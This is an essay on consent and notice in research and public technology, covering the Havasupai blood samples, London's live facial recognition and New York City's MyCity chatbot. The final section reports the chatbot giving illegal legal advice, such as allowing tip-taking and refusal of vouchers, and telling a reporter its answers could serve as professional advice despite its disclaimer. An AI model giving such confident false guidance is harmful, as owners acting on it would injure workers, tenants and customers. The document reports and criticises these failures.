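The diabetes study began in 1989, when a member of the Tribe asked John Martin to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin, an anthropologist at the university, had worked with the Havasupai since 1963. He brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, though he did not rule it out. Almost immediately, Markow prepared an application for a grant to study schizophrenia in the Tribe, and won the grant. This account comes from a ruling by the Arizona Court of Appeals, *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), which decided only a procedural question. No court tried the facts, and Markow has denied any wrongdoing.

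The council gave permission in May 1990 for research into a genetic link with diabetes, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, an article on what African countries can learn from such cases. Flores, Hanlon and colleagues (2008), writing for the donors who later sued, say in *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief* that Havasupai members at first resisted giving blood, but that many then agreed because they trusted the researchers and wanted to do something about diabetes.

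Sources disagree about how many people gave blood and whether they consented in writing. The Arizona Court of Appeals counted more than 200 donors between 1990 and 1992. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, a guide to research with American Indians and Alaska Natives, reports about 400 by 1994, all of whom signed a consent form. The article on genomic sovereignty reports that nobody sought written consent. Both agree that the purpose stated on the form was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", and that members believed they were giving blood for diabetes research.

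The university's ethics board had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. The donors said nobody had made the schizophrenia study clear to them. Mental illness carried a heavy stigma in the Tribe, and they said they would have refused.

### Thirteen years of other studies

In November 1991 Markow reported that Havasupai members' genes varied too little to support a genetic explanation of diabetes in the tribe. But researchers at Arizona State, the University of Arizona and elsewhere kept using the samples and produced at least four doctoral dissertations and a number of papers. Some concerned schizophrenia or inbreeding. Others supported the theory that the ancestors of Native Americans migrated from Asia, which contradicts the Havasupai belief that their people originated in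 the Grand Canyon.

Martin, who thought the project had ended, found out about the other research in 2002. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the Tribe, attended a graduate student's dissertation defence and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission. The Arizona Court of Appeals called the answer "equivocal at best". A few days later Martin told the tribal council that the university might have mishandled the samples. In May the Tribe banished the university's professors and employees from the reservation. The Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the state's public universities, hired a lawyer to investigate, and the lawyer produced a 152-page report with 319 exhibits.

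Tilousi and 51 other members sued in February 2004, and the Tribe, which had offered to settle for $50 million, sued separately in March. A federal court dismissed the claims the Tribe had brought on its members' behalf but let it pursue its own. In 2007 a state judge dismissed both cases because the plaintiffs' letters to the state had not given enough facts to justify the sums they demanded. The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed this in November 2008, with one judge dissenting. By then, more than four years after the first suit, the courts had not considered whether anyone had consented to the later studies.

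The parties settled in April 2010. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology, the return of the blood samples, payments to 41 plaintiffs and scholarships at the three state universities. They also promised, but only to look together for outside money to build a clinic and a high school. The payments totaled $700,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010), or about $17,000 each if split equally. In August 2003, the first 29 plaintiffs had offered to settle for $45,000 each.

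### Use beyond the agreed purpose

A better consent form could have prevented only one of the Havasupai's two complaints, which was that researchers had used the blood for purposes the donors never agreed to.

Read literally, the form covered the schizophrenia research, because schizophrenia is a behavioural or medical disorder, but not the research on ancient migration. Even this reading favours the university too much, because the donors agreed to the study that the researchers had described, which was about diabetes. The form's vague wording may have satisfied an ethics board, but the donors could not tell from it that their blood might be used to study schizophrenia.

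Markow was already seeking money for schizophrenia research when the project began, and the researchers could easily have disclosed this plan. The university therefore could not excuse the schizophrenia research on the grounds that nobody can foresee how scientists will use a sample years later, though that excuse might apply to the migration studies.

For unforeseeable uses, researchers can go back and ask for consent again, but many guidelines do not require this. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, which reviewed 38 sets of guidelines, found that some recommend broad consent to "future research", which leaves researchers to decide what the phrase includes. Public agencies face a similar temptation to reuse their files. For example, a tenant gives the housing office payslips so that it can assess one claim for rent aid. Some years later, the office has a large collection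 of payslips and a vendor who would like to train a model on them.

### Harm to people who never gave blood

Even a perfect consent form would not have resolved the other complaint, because one member cannot waive another's protection by signing it. A paper about inbreeding among the Havasupai describes the whole Tribe, including members who refused to give blood and children born later. The Tribe had about 650 registered members at the time of the settlement, so on any count of the donors, many people bore the stigma of these studies without having been asked for anything.

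Removing the donors' names would not have protected the Havasupai either. A study can stigmatise a whole group without identifying any donor if the label on the collection still names the group. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that American regulators at the time also treated research on samples without identifying details as outside the rules on human subjects.

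A group's claim on this basis has limits. Archaeologists could publish the same theory of migration using evidence from Siberia and Alaska, and the Havasupai would have no right to stop them, however painful they found it. But the Tribe could reasonably control the use of blood that its members had supplied, on terms its council had approved. The migration studies wronged the Tribe because they used its members' donated blood to contradict its beliefs, and contradicting those beliefs with other evidence would not have been the same wrong.

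### Which communities can give permission

If individual consent forms cannot protect a group, the obvious remedy is to ask the group. In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, Weijer and Emanuel (2000) tried to work out when this makes sense. They identified the features of communities that matter for research and sorted communities into types by those features. They then listed possible protections, worked out which features each one depends on, and matched protections to types. Depending on the type of community, researchers may need to consult it and get its consent, only consult it, or do nothing beyond following the usual rules.

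A community can consent only if it has a legitimate political authority that can make binding decisions for its members, such as a legislature, a mayor or a tribal council. Ashkenazi Jews share a history and some genetic risks, and a study that links them to breast cancer could expose all of them to discrimination. Researchers can consult Ashkenazi organisations but can't obtain the group's consent, because no such authority governs it.

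Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012), in *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, applied this idea to trials that assign whole villages, schools or clinics to one treatment or another. People often cannot avoid a treatment aimed at everyone around them, just as they often cannot avoid an AI system their city deploys. A leader may give permission only if they have legitimate authority over the people concerned and that authority covers the decision. Gallo and colleagues judge legitimacy by whether the people significantly affected are broadly satisfied with the leader's power to make such decisions. For example, a mayor trusted to run the water supply may have no authority to enroll the town in a drug trial.

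Even a leader who passes this test cannot consent for individuals. The leader can keep a trial out of the community, but agreeing to it only allows researchers to approach each person and ask. The members are competent adults who have rarely authorised anyone to make such choices for them, and the leader doesn't know their wishes in any detail. It can be hard even to find out who gave permission. Only 69 of the 300 published trials that the team sampled clearly identified a gatekeeper, yet 95 per cent of the 181 trial authors who replied to the team's survey said there had been one.

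The Havasupai council would pass the test, and in 1990 it gave permission before members gave blood. The Tribe therefore had two layers of protection, the council's permission and the donors' consent, and both failed. Both covered diabetes, but neither let the council or the donors see what happened to the samples afterwards. The council eventually used its power to refuse when it banished the university, but the papers had already been published.

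Satisfaction with leaders is also hard to measure when people don't know what their leaders have decided. In 2002 the Navajo Nation, a much larger tribe, placed a moratorium on all genetic research. *Perspectives on Genetic Research* later surveyed 690 Navajo people and found that 63 per cent were unaware of it. The moratorium may still bind those people, as most laws bind people who have never heard of them, but it is hard to describe them as satisfied with it.

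### Free, prior and informed consent

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, is the best-known statement of group consent. Consent must be free and informed, as a patient's must be. It must also be prior, which means the people concerned can decide before the work starts, with enough time to deliberate in their own way. The Havasupai council's permission in 1990 seems to have been free and prior, but the council was informed only about the diabetes research.

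The requirement is stronger in some articles than in others. The Declaration forbids governments to relocate indigenous peoples or store hazardous materials on their land without their consent. For new laws and for projects that affect their land, it requires governments to consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Lawyers disagree about whether a people can veto a project under that wording, or a government that has honestly sought agreement may go ahead without it. The Declaration is not a treaty and does not bind states as one would. It also recognises indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage, including "human and genetic resources".

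Under the Declaration, governments must deal with a people's own representative institutions and cannot pick a convenient spokesperson instead. This protects the people as a group against outsiders, but it does much less for a member who disagrees with those institutions. For this reason, in research ethics the group's consent supplements the individual's and never replaces it.

### Members who disagree with their leaders

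For *A qualitative study using traditional community assemblies to investigate community perspectives*, Vreeman, Kamaara and colleagues (2012) asked two *mabaraza* in western Kenya about leaders' authority. *Mabaraza* are public meetings where people traditionally discuss shared concerns. The 108 participants, 79 men and 29 women, wanted researchers to explain a study to the community before approaching individuals. Some thought a chosen leader could then decide for everyone else. But participants generally thought community consent should supplement individual consent rather than replace it, with a possible exception for orphans and neglected children.

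They also asked much more about benefits than about risks. An assembly might therefore approve a study that promised the village a borehole, even if it endangered the few people who took part.

Local chiefs had called both meetings, and 48 of the 108 people present were chiefs or village elders, so people may have found it hard to criticise chiefs there. Vreeman and colleagues warn that women, younger people and poorer families may not speak freely at such meetings, although the facilitator deliberately called on women and people who had stayed quiet. Nobody discussed what should happen if someone wanted to leave a study that the community had approved.

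In *Perceptions of consent, permission structures and approaches to the community* (2014), Kengne-Ouafo, Nji and colleagues report more open disagreement in North West Cameroon. They ran 11 focus groups with 107 people, separated by age and sex, and interviewed another 72. Most participants said that researchers should first ask the *fon*, the traditional ruler, and many thought the head of each family should then decide for the household. Most of the women agreed that he should decide, because the father would have to answer for it if anything went wrong. Unlike a deployer's warning, this arrangement at least gives the decision and the blame to the same person.

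Others objected. Some women said that fathers are not always right and that a woman could sometimes decide for herself. Men and women under 25 said they were old enough to choose. One health worker reported that about 97 per cent of people took part when the request went through the traditional council. That may reflect trust in the council, but Kengne-Ouafo and colleagues also suggest that people may fear exclusion from community life if they refuse.

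The most recent of these studies is *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model* (Ogunrin, 2026), from a Yoruba community in south-west Nigeria. Ogunrin interviewed 30 medical researchers and four community leaders, and held 15 focus groups with 50 residents, about giving blood or tissue to a biobank, a store of samples for future research. About 80 per cent of the researchers, three of the four leaders and 60 per cent of the focus-group participants said that people remain free to decide for themselves, regardless of what the community's ruler has approved. Six researchers thought individual consent would be little more than a formality once the leaders had approved.

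The leaders also wrongly predicted that their members would reject "blanket" consent, which allows any future use of a sample. Most of the older adults were content with blanket consent or a slightly more restricted version. Participants aged 18 to 30 wanted researchers to ask permission again before each new study, which is what the Havasupai donors needed. A leader who spoke for the whole community would have misrepresented one of these age groups.

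All three studies were small and partly hand-picked their participants, so the percentages do not describe whole populations. They are enough to show that a leader's agreement is weak evidence of what any particular member would say. Individual consent protects a young woman in Cameroon whose *fon* says yes when she would say no. (It cannot help her if she wants to join a study he has refused.)

### Applicants, passers-by and motorists

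That protection disappears when a system covers everybody, as a street camera does. The deployer would need consent from a body with authority to refuse on behalf of everyone the camera films, and there usually isn't one.

Even researchers who set out to engage communities have no standard way of defining them. Tindana, de Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Community engagement strategies for genomic studies in Africa*, reviewed 38 articles and found communities defined by place, ethnicity, disease or trade. People generally know these things about themselves. But a scoring model can also single out a group that no one recognises, and that most of its members don't know they belong to, such as households whose mix of irregular wages and recent moves produces a low score.

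Applicants for rent aid know they have applied, and a tenants' union might speak up for them, but most never chose it to represent them. Amsterdam's Participation Council represents people on benefits, but it can only advise the city. Motorists' clubs have millions of members, but a driver who joins one for breakdown cover has not authorised it to accept number-plate cameras on her behalf. Passers-by have only the street in common, so they have no obvious representative.

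Under the test that Gallo and colleagues propose, none of these groups can give community consent, and a deployer should not present a residents' panel's enthusiasm as such consent. Consultation would still be worthwhile, but the deployer would need another justification for going ahead. In research, an ethics committee may waive individual consent if the study would otherwise be infeasible and poses no more than minimal risk. A model that helps decide who loses a home would pose more than minimal risk.

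The housing office's model could also harm people whose files were not used to train it, just as the Havasupai research harmed people who never gave blood. Suppose every past applicant had agreed to let the office train the model on their files. If the model learned from those files to give lower scores to people who earn cash wages, it would harm new applicants, and the earlier applicants had no right to accept that harm for them.

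*Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel, 2026) argues that looking for a body to speak for each group is usually a mistake. Steel holds that in a democratic state, research that complies with the law already has the community's permission, because voters can change the law. One of Steel's examples is a French trial of an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men. If gay men as a group should decide because the trial affects them all, then other sexually active people could also demand a say, since resistant bacteria would spread to them. The same reasoning would extend to more and more groups, and Steel considers an elected government the best available way to weigh everyone's interests. Steel accepts that some states cannot speak for some of their minorities, but wants to keep this exception narrow because otherwise every tax and zoning rule would also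 lack authority over marginalised groups.

The argument is quite convincing when applied to motorists and passers-by, who together make up nearly all of the electorate, but less so when applied to rent aid applicants, whom the majority can easily outvote or forget. For the Havasupai, it arguably supports the tribal council's claim to decide, since the council is a government.

But Steel also treats compliance with general law as permission, which is harder to accept for an opaque system. A city council that votes on a particular surveillance tool has at least considered it. If the housing office bought its model out of an ordinary software budget, the council may never have known it existed. In that case, the council no more approved scoring tenants than the Havasupai council approved studies of ancient migration when it agreed to diabetes research.

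## Facial recognition on London streets: signs as public notice

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scans the faces of people walking down public streets and puts up signs to tell them so. Nobody has the authority to consent for everyone on a pavement. In *Live facial recognition in London*, Garbett (2026), a London Assembly member who wants the Met to stop expanding its use of the technology, points out that no Act of Parliament specifically allows the practice. The police rely on their general duty to prevent and detect crime, and cite the signs as evidence that the scanning is not secret.

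### From watchlist to arrest

Before each operation, the police compile a watchlist of people they are looking for. According to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), the list includes about 17,000 people, whose images are mainly custody photographs. Software converts each photograph into a biometric template, a set of numbers that represents the person's facial features.

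According to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a camera films everyone who enters the "zone of recognition", the area in which it can capture a reliable image of a face. The software makes a template for each person, compares it with those on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. A score above a pre-set threshold triggers an alert. The Met has used a threshold of 0.64 since 25 July 2024, up from 0.6. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people the police want.

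A trained officer compares the two images and decides whether the match looks right and whether to approach the person. Under the Met's policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest or a search, although officers should generally speak to the person. If there is no alert, the software blurs the passer-by's face on the officers' screens and immediately deletes their template. The police delete the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the footage within 31 days.

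### What the police tell passers-by

The police should announce each operation beforehand on their website or social media, unless it is urgent or an announcement would compromise intelligence. On the day, they must put signs or an equivalent outside the zone of recognition, so that people can learn about the cameras before walking into view. They also bring marked vehicles and officers who can answer questions. The signs are brief. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reproduces one from Lewisham with the words "Police Live Facial Recognition in Operation".

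A Metropolitan Police leaflet from 2023 explains the watchlist, the scan, the officer's decision and the deletion of data, and includes a scannable code linking to the force's website. It omits the error rate, the size of the watchlist, whether people may turn back or cover their faces, and what happens to someone who refuses to prove their identity.

The leaflet also describes the watchlist more narrowly than the Met's current policy does. It says the police are looking for people "wanted by the police or the courts". Under the policy adopted in September 2024, a watchlist can also include missing people, victims of serious crime and people under certain court orders, whether or not they have broken those orders. At an operation in Victoria, central London, Reuters saw officers stop a man, question him briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions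 and that there was no warrant for his arrest.

The Metropolitan Police website discloses much more. It links to the policy, assessments of the effects on privacy and equality, a study of the software's accuracy and an annual report, though in November 2026 the page still promised updated policy documents by March 2026. In practice, most passers-by get notice without this disclosure, because only those who go looking for it find it. A shopper who first learns of the system from a sign would have to stop on the pavement and read several long documents to find out how often it makes mistakes.

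### The Croydon pilot

The Met has usually run its cameras from vans. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, it mounted them on lampposts and other street furniture. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 passers-by. The number of different people is probably lower than 470,000, since many must have used the same street repeatedly.

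The police consider the pilot a success. One arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert and no wrongful arrests, and says that more than 60 per cent of those arrested had committed their offences in Croydon. The cameras ran only while officers were present, so residents were not scanned continuously. But the cameras remain on the lampposts, and the Met has said it will keep using them.

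Garbett told Computer Weekly that the Met had promised to consult the local community, but that councillors in Croydon said it had not. A London borough can object to police facial recognition, but it does not control the police. In Newham, in east London, the borough council passed a motion calling for the technology's suspension, and the Met has since used it there 31 times. In Detroit, by contrast, the city's own institutions had a formal say over police use of the technology.

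### How a low error rate can produce many wrong stops

In the year to September 2025, the system scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, each of which wrongly matched a passer-by to someone on the watchlist. None of the ten led to an arrest.

The false alert rate has varied a lot. Between January and early September 2024, while the Met was raising its threshold, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces. In earlier tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, a threshold of 0.6 gave about one false match per 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 people, but only one per 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. A longer list contains more people whom an innocent passer-by might resemble. Because the error rate depends on the watchlist's length and the threshold as well as the software, a sign that quoted last year's rate could be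 wrong about today's operation.

Even with an accurate false-alert rate, people could not judge how far to trust an alert without knowing how many people on the watchlist walk past. The number of false alerts is roughly the number of passers-by multiplied by the false-alert rate. The number of correct alerts is the number of listed people who pass multiplied by the share of them that the system recognises. If few listed people pass, false alerts can outnumber correct ones even when the false-alert rate is low.

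For example, suppose a million people pass the cameras, and the system recognises nine in ten of those on the watchlist. The table shows what share of the alerts would point to the wrong person.

| False-alert rate | 1,000 listed people pass | 100 listed people pass | 10 listed people pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300,000 faces | 0.4% | 4% | 27% |
| 1 in 33,435 faces | 3% | 25% | 77% |
| 1 in 6,000 faces | 16% | 65% | 95% |

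The Met's operations have mostly resembled the left-hand column. In the 2024 period, 2.1 per cent of its alerts were false, which implies roughly one alert for every 700 faces. Wanted people are apparently quite common in the places the Met chooses, or at least the watchlist is broad enough that many passers-by are on it.

The railways have been different. British Transport Police, a separate force, tried the technology at London stations with a narrower watchlist of people linked to serious offences. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) gives the result after more than 330,000 faces. The false-alert rate was about as low as the Met's, yet the only alert was wrong. (Big Brother Watch is a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology.)

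The number of wrong stops also grows with the number of scans. If each of London's nine million or so residents passed one camera a day, a rate of one in 300,000 would produce about 11,000 false alerts a year. Eight of the 12 false alerts between January and early October 2025 led to police contact with the person, and at that ratio there would be about 7,300 such contacts a year. Twelve cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the Met is nowhere near scanning on this scale, but an error rate that seems negligible with a few vans could matter a great deal if cameras covered the city.

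The errors also fall unevenly. Eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten is a small sample, but about one Londoner in seven is Black. Even if half of those scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 18. Unbiased software could still produce this imbalance if a watchlist contained a disproportionate number of Black people, because Black passers-by would have more chances to resemble someone on it.

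An average rate also hides the higher risk to people who closely resemble someone on the watchlist, such as a brother. They may trigger an alert every time they pass, and may not know why until an officer stops them.

### Is walking past a sign consent?

A person's presence can express consent. A football fan who reads on the ticket that stewards search bags and then enters the ground has plausibly agreed to a search. The club has made the search a condition of entry, everyone understands this, and a fan who objects can stay at home.

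John Locke extended this kind of reasoning to government in 1689, arguing that even a person travelling on the highway tacitly consents to the country's laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on daily wages has no free choice to leave, so his staying doesn't prove that he consents. A commuter in Croydon has more options than Hume's peasant, but the objection still has some force. People already have a right to use the pavement and usually need it to get somewhere, so walking past a sign doesn't show that they accept being scanned.

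Some people can avoid the cameras more easily than others. A tourist who meets a police van one afternoon may need only a five-minute detour. A market trader whose stall is within view of the camera would lose a day's income by staying away, and a wheelchair user may have no other step-free route. Fixed cameras are harder to avoid because people who live or work nearby would have to change their routine permanently. The advance announcements help only those who check them before leaving home, and it is unclear whether people read notices at all.

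Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, avoids protests and public events where the police use facial recognition, as William Page, a law lecturer at Birmingham, notes in an article for Inforrm. She can refuse the scan only by giving up a chance to protest. The Met's own policy tells officers to consider whether the cameras might deter people from attending lawful assemblies.

At least one person who covered his face drew more police attention than if he had left it showing. During a trial in Romford, east London, in early 2019, a man pulled his clothing up over his chin as he approached the cameras. Officers stopped him and photographed him anyway, although the Met had said that avoiding the cameras was not in itself suspicious. After an angry exchange, they fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour because of his conduct during the argument.

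The police could hardly offer a true opt-out, because the system exists to find people who don't want to be found, and those people would be the first to use an exemption. This is a respectable reason for not asking permission, but the police cannot then treat walking past the sign as permission, so if the scanning is legitimate, it must be for some reason other than the consent of passers-by.

### Thompson and Carlo

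Shaun Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people in London away from violence. On 23 February 2024 he walked past the cameras near London Bridge, and the system matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted that they had the right man, but they still questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints.

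According to the judgment, Thompson confirmed his identity with a photograph of his passport on his phone. In a statement published by Big Brother Watch, Thompson said that bank cards and a passport had not been enough to convince the officers. According to Big Brother Watch's account, the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and officers inspected him for scars and tattoos. The Met later paid him a settlement, so it bore some of the consequences of the mistake.

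Thompson and Carlo also challenged the Met's September 2024 policy in the High Court. They argued that it breached the rights to private life, free expression and free assembly under Articles 8, 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A state can restrict these rights only through rules with the "quality of law", which means that the public must be able to find and understand the rules, and that the rules must be clear enough to prevent officials from acting arbitrarily.

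South Wales Police had failed this test in 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, whose face the force's cameras had scanned. The force's rules did not adequately specify who could be put on a watchlist or where the cameras could be used. But the court thought the effect on Bridges himself was negligible, because the police had not matched him to a watchlist or stopped him. It added that the scanning of many other people did not give this small effect more weight.

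The Met's policy is more specific and allows the cameras in three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, or where intelligence suggests that a particular listed person will appear. To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each one using crime data. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for the local police area.

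On 21 April 2026 the judges dismissed the claim. As the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains, they found that the limits on why, where and against whom the police could use the system worked together to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants had objected that officers could also identify hotspots from "operational experience". The judges took this to mean the force's collective knowledge, which officers must apply within set criteria, rather than an individual's hunch.

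Big Brother Watch complains that the definition of a hotspot still covers the vast majority of London. Its expert, a professor of operational research, analysed how much of the city the policy covered, but the judges refused to admit his reports because they did not help to resolve the legal issues. The complaint is more plausible than "the top quarter" suggests, because the police may also use the cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. An isolated hexagon covers about a tenth of a square kilometre, but adding a 300-metre margin increases that to about three-quarters. Hotspots tend to cluster, so their margins overlap and the total area grows by less than this, but it could still be far more than a quarter of the city.

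Page makes a different criticism, that the case was too narrow to settle whether the system is lawful in general. The claimants did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate, so the judges never decided whether it was necessary. The claimants also did not bring a developed case on racial discrimination. The judges declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, because they regarded doing so as speculation about the future. Thompson announced on the day of the ruling that he would appeal.

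Consent played almost no part in the decision. The judges noted the claimants' concern that police could scan people without their consent or knowledge, but nobody asked them to rule that consent was necessary. They stressed that the merits of facial recognition were not a matter for the court. In a passage quoted by Twickenham Nub News, they found that the policy on live facial recognition (LFR) lets people foresee, to a reasonable degree, "the consequences of travelling in an area of London where LFR is in use". People can foresee those consequences without having any say in them. The test protects people from arbitrary decisions by police officers, which is valuable, but the police can pass it without asking anyone for consent.

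### Public support, and more cameras

The police also cite public support for the technology. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on it, told Reuters that in quarterly surveys about 80 per cent of the public support its use. After the ruling, the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, made the same point in a Metropolitan Police statement and called the deployments "clearly signposted and highly visible".

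Londoners' views were more qualified in a separate 2026 poll by the research company Opinium. Jaffer reports that 70 per cent supported some police use of facial recognition, but more than half wanted it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. Two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, half saw a risk of racial bias, and 72 per cent wanted the public to have a say in how the police use it. The company that commissioned the poll sells face verification, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, and its chief executive used the results to call for transparency and consultation.

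These results are compatible, because many people evidently want the police to catch violent offenders with the cameras and also want a say in the rules. High support is a good reason for elected politicians to consider authorising the system, but it is not consent from those who oppose it, just as the approval of most PAMPer patients could not count as consent from those who would have opted out. If Croydon's passers-by shared the views in the Met's surveys, people who did not support the cameras accounted for about 94,000 of the 470,000 recorded passes.

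The government has promised a legal framework, and the Home Office consulted the public for ten weeks from December 2025. The Met has meanwhile kept expanding its use of live facial recognition. In May 2026 it used the system at a protest for the first time, on the approaches to an anti-immigration march, citing intelligence about a threat to public safety. It then announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho. Local Government Lawyer reports that Westminster City Council and local business groups back the expansion, which gives it more local support than Croydon's councillors describe. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that permanent cameras were due on Oxford Street in December, in time for Christmas shopping. Parliament can still vote on all this, but only after cameras have been installed on lampposts.

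In November 2026 the Met also began a six-month trial of handheld devices that let an officer photograph someone's face and check their identity on the spot. Big Brother Watch (2026) says that 100 officers are taking part and that they scan people without their consent. It also reports that when police in South Wales used similar devices, Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of the scans but 7 per cent of the population.

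Police lose one of their best excuses for relying on signs when they use handheld scanners, because an officer who holds a device up to one person's face could ask first. Nobody can ask every shopper on Oxford Street for permission, but in emergency research the FDA lets doctors proceed without consent only when asking is not feasible. There may be good reasons to scan a suspect who refuses, as there are for taking fingerprints after an arrest, but the police would then be relying on a legal power to compel people, whose limits Parliament would normally set.

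## New York City's business chatbot: a warning label and who answers for errors

New York City posted the warning about its MyCity chatbot on the bot's own web page, where business owners went to ask about city rules. If owners had acted on the bot's wrong answers, much of the harm would have fallen on workers, tenants and customers, who had no reason to visit that page. London's police at least put their signs on the streets where they scan people's faces.

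### The launch

Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot on 16 October 2023. Business owners could type in a question about permits or regulations and get a written answer at any hour, instead of searching city websites or waiting on the phone. The bot used a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. The city restricted the bot's sources to pages from the Department of Small Business Services. That makes errors less likely, but a model can still misstate what a page says or add a plausible claim that appears on none of them.

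In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office told business owners to expect "actionable and trusted information" from the chatbot, including advice on how to avoid violations and fines. The bot's page, shown in a screenshot in Government Technology's *NYC Releases AI Action Plan, Business-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023), was more cautious. Under capabilities, the city described the bot as "trained to provide you official NYC business information". Under limitations, it warned that the bot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", but readers had no way to tell which answers would be incorrect.

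### Wrong answers about the law

In March 2024 reporters at a nonprofit newsroom published the results of their tests in The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2024). Three of the errors became well known:

- **Tips.** The bot answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal.
- **Housing vouchers.** It answered that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal rent vouchers. City law forbids this, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. Ten members of staff asked the question separately and all got the same wrong answer, although the bot had once answered a reporter correctly.
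- **Cash.** It answered that a restaurant could refuse cash. Since 2020 the city has required businesses to accept it, to protect customers who have no bank account.

When Rosalind Black, the housing director at Legal Services NYC, tested the bot, she got the answer that a landlord could lock out a tenant, which is illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days. The following week, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* another answer, that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. According to a third answer, a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it assessed the damage and informed its customers. The city kept the bot available while it assessed the errors and warned users about them.

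No one has shown that a business owner acted on the chatbot's wrong answers, and The Markup wrote that it was hard to know whether any had. The head of a restaurant association had heard from an owner who noticed mistakes, but owners who didn't notice them would not have known to report them.

### How the city changed the warning

A city spokesperson defended the bot by pointing out that the site told users about "potential risks" and encouraged them to double-check, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*. Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the bot online. He defended releasing a tool and then fixing it, saying "this is how it's done". Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called that approach "reckless and irresponsible".

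The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city also rewrote the warning. The city revised the wording again before the bot's last weeks.

| Date | What the page told users about errors | What the page asked of users |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The bot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content" | Verify the answers |
| April 2024 | The bot is "a beta product" and its answers may be "inaccurate or incomplete" | Always double-check, and do not treat answers as legal or professional advice |
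| January 2026 | Answers may "occasionally" be inaccurate or incomplete | Ask only about city government, and accept the bot's limitations before using it |

Each version of the warning required more of users, but none gave an error rate or named a subject on which the bot was unreliable. The bot's answers could also contradict the warning. When The Markup asked whether it could use the bot for professional business advice, the bot said yes.

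At a city council hearing in September 2024, a council member said that business owners had received inaccurate information from the chatbot as recently as the week before. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, replied that the city had moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model to GPT-4 that summer, and that there were few wrong answers beyond those already reported. According to the transcript, the bot now directed people to the disclaimer if they asked about other subjects (citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). A month later, another official could not tell the council how the city had tested the bot before launch, but mentioned its openness about limitations (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024).

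The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) gave better figures. The technology office claimed an accuracy above 95 per cent. The auditors recalculated the rate for August 2025 from the number of questions people had asked, and got between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent. Some of the remaining responses may have been refusals to answer rather than wrong answers. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 were dissatisfied. People with a complaint are more likely to leave a rating, so this probably overstates dissatisfaction among all users. The office had no plans to end the beta test.

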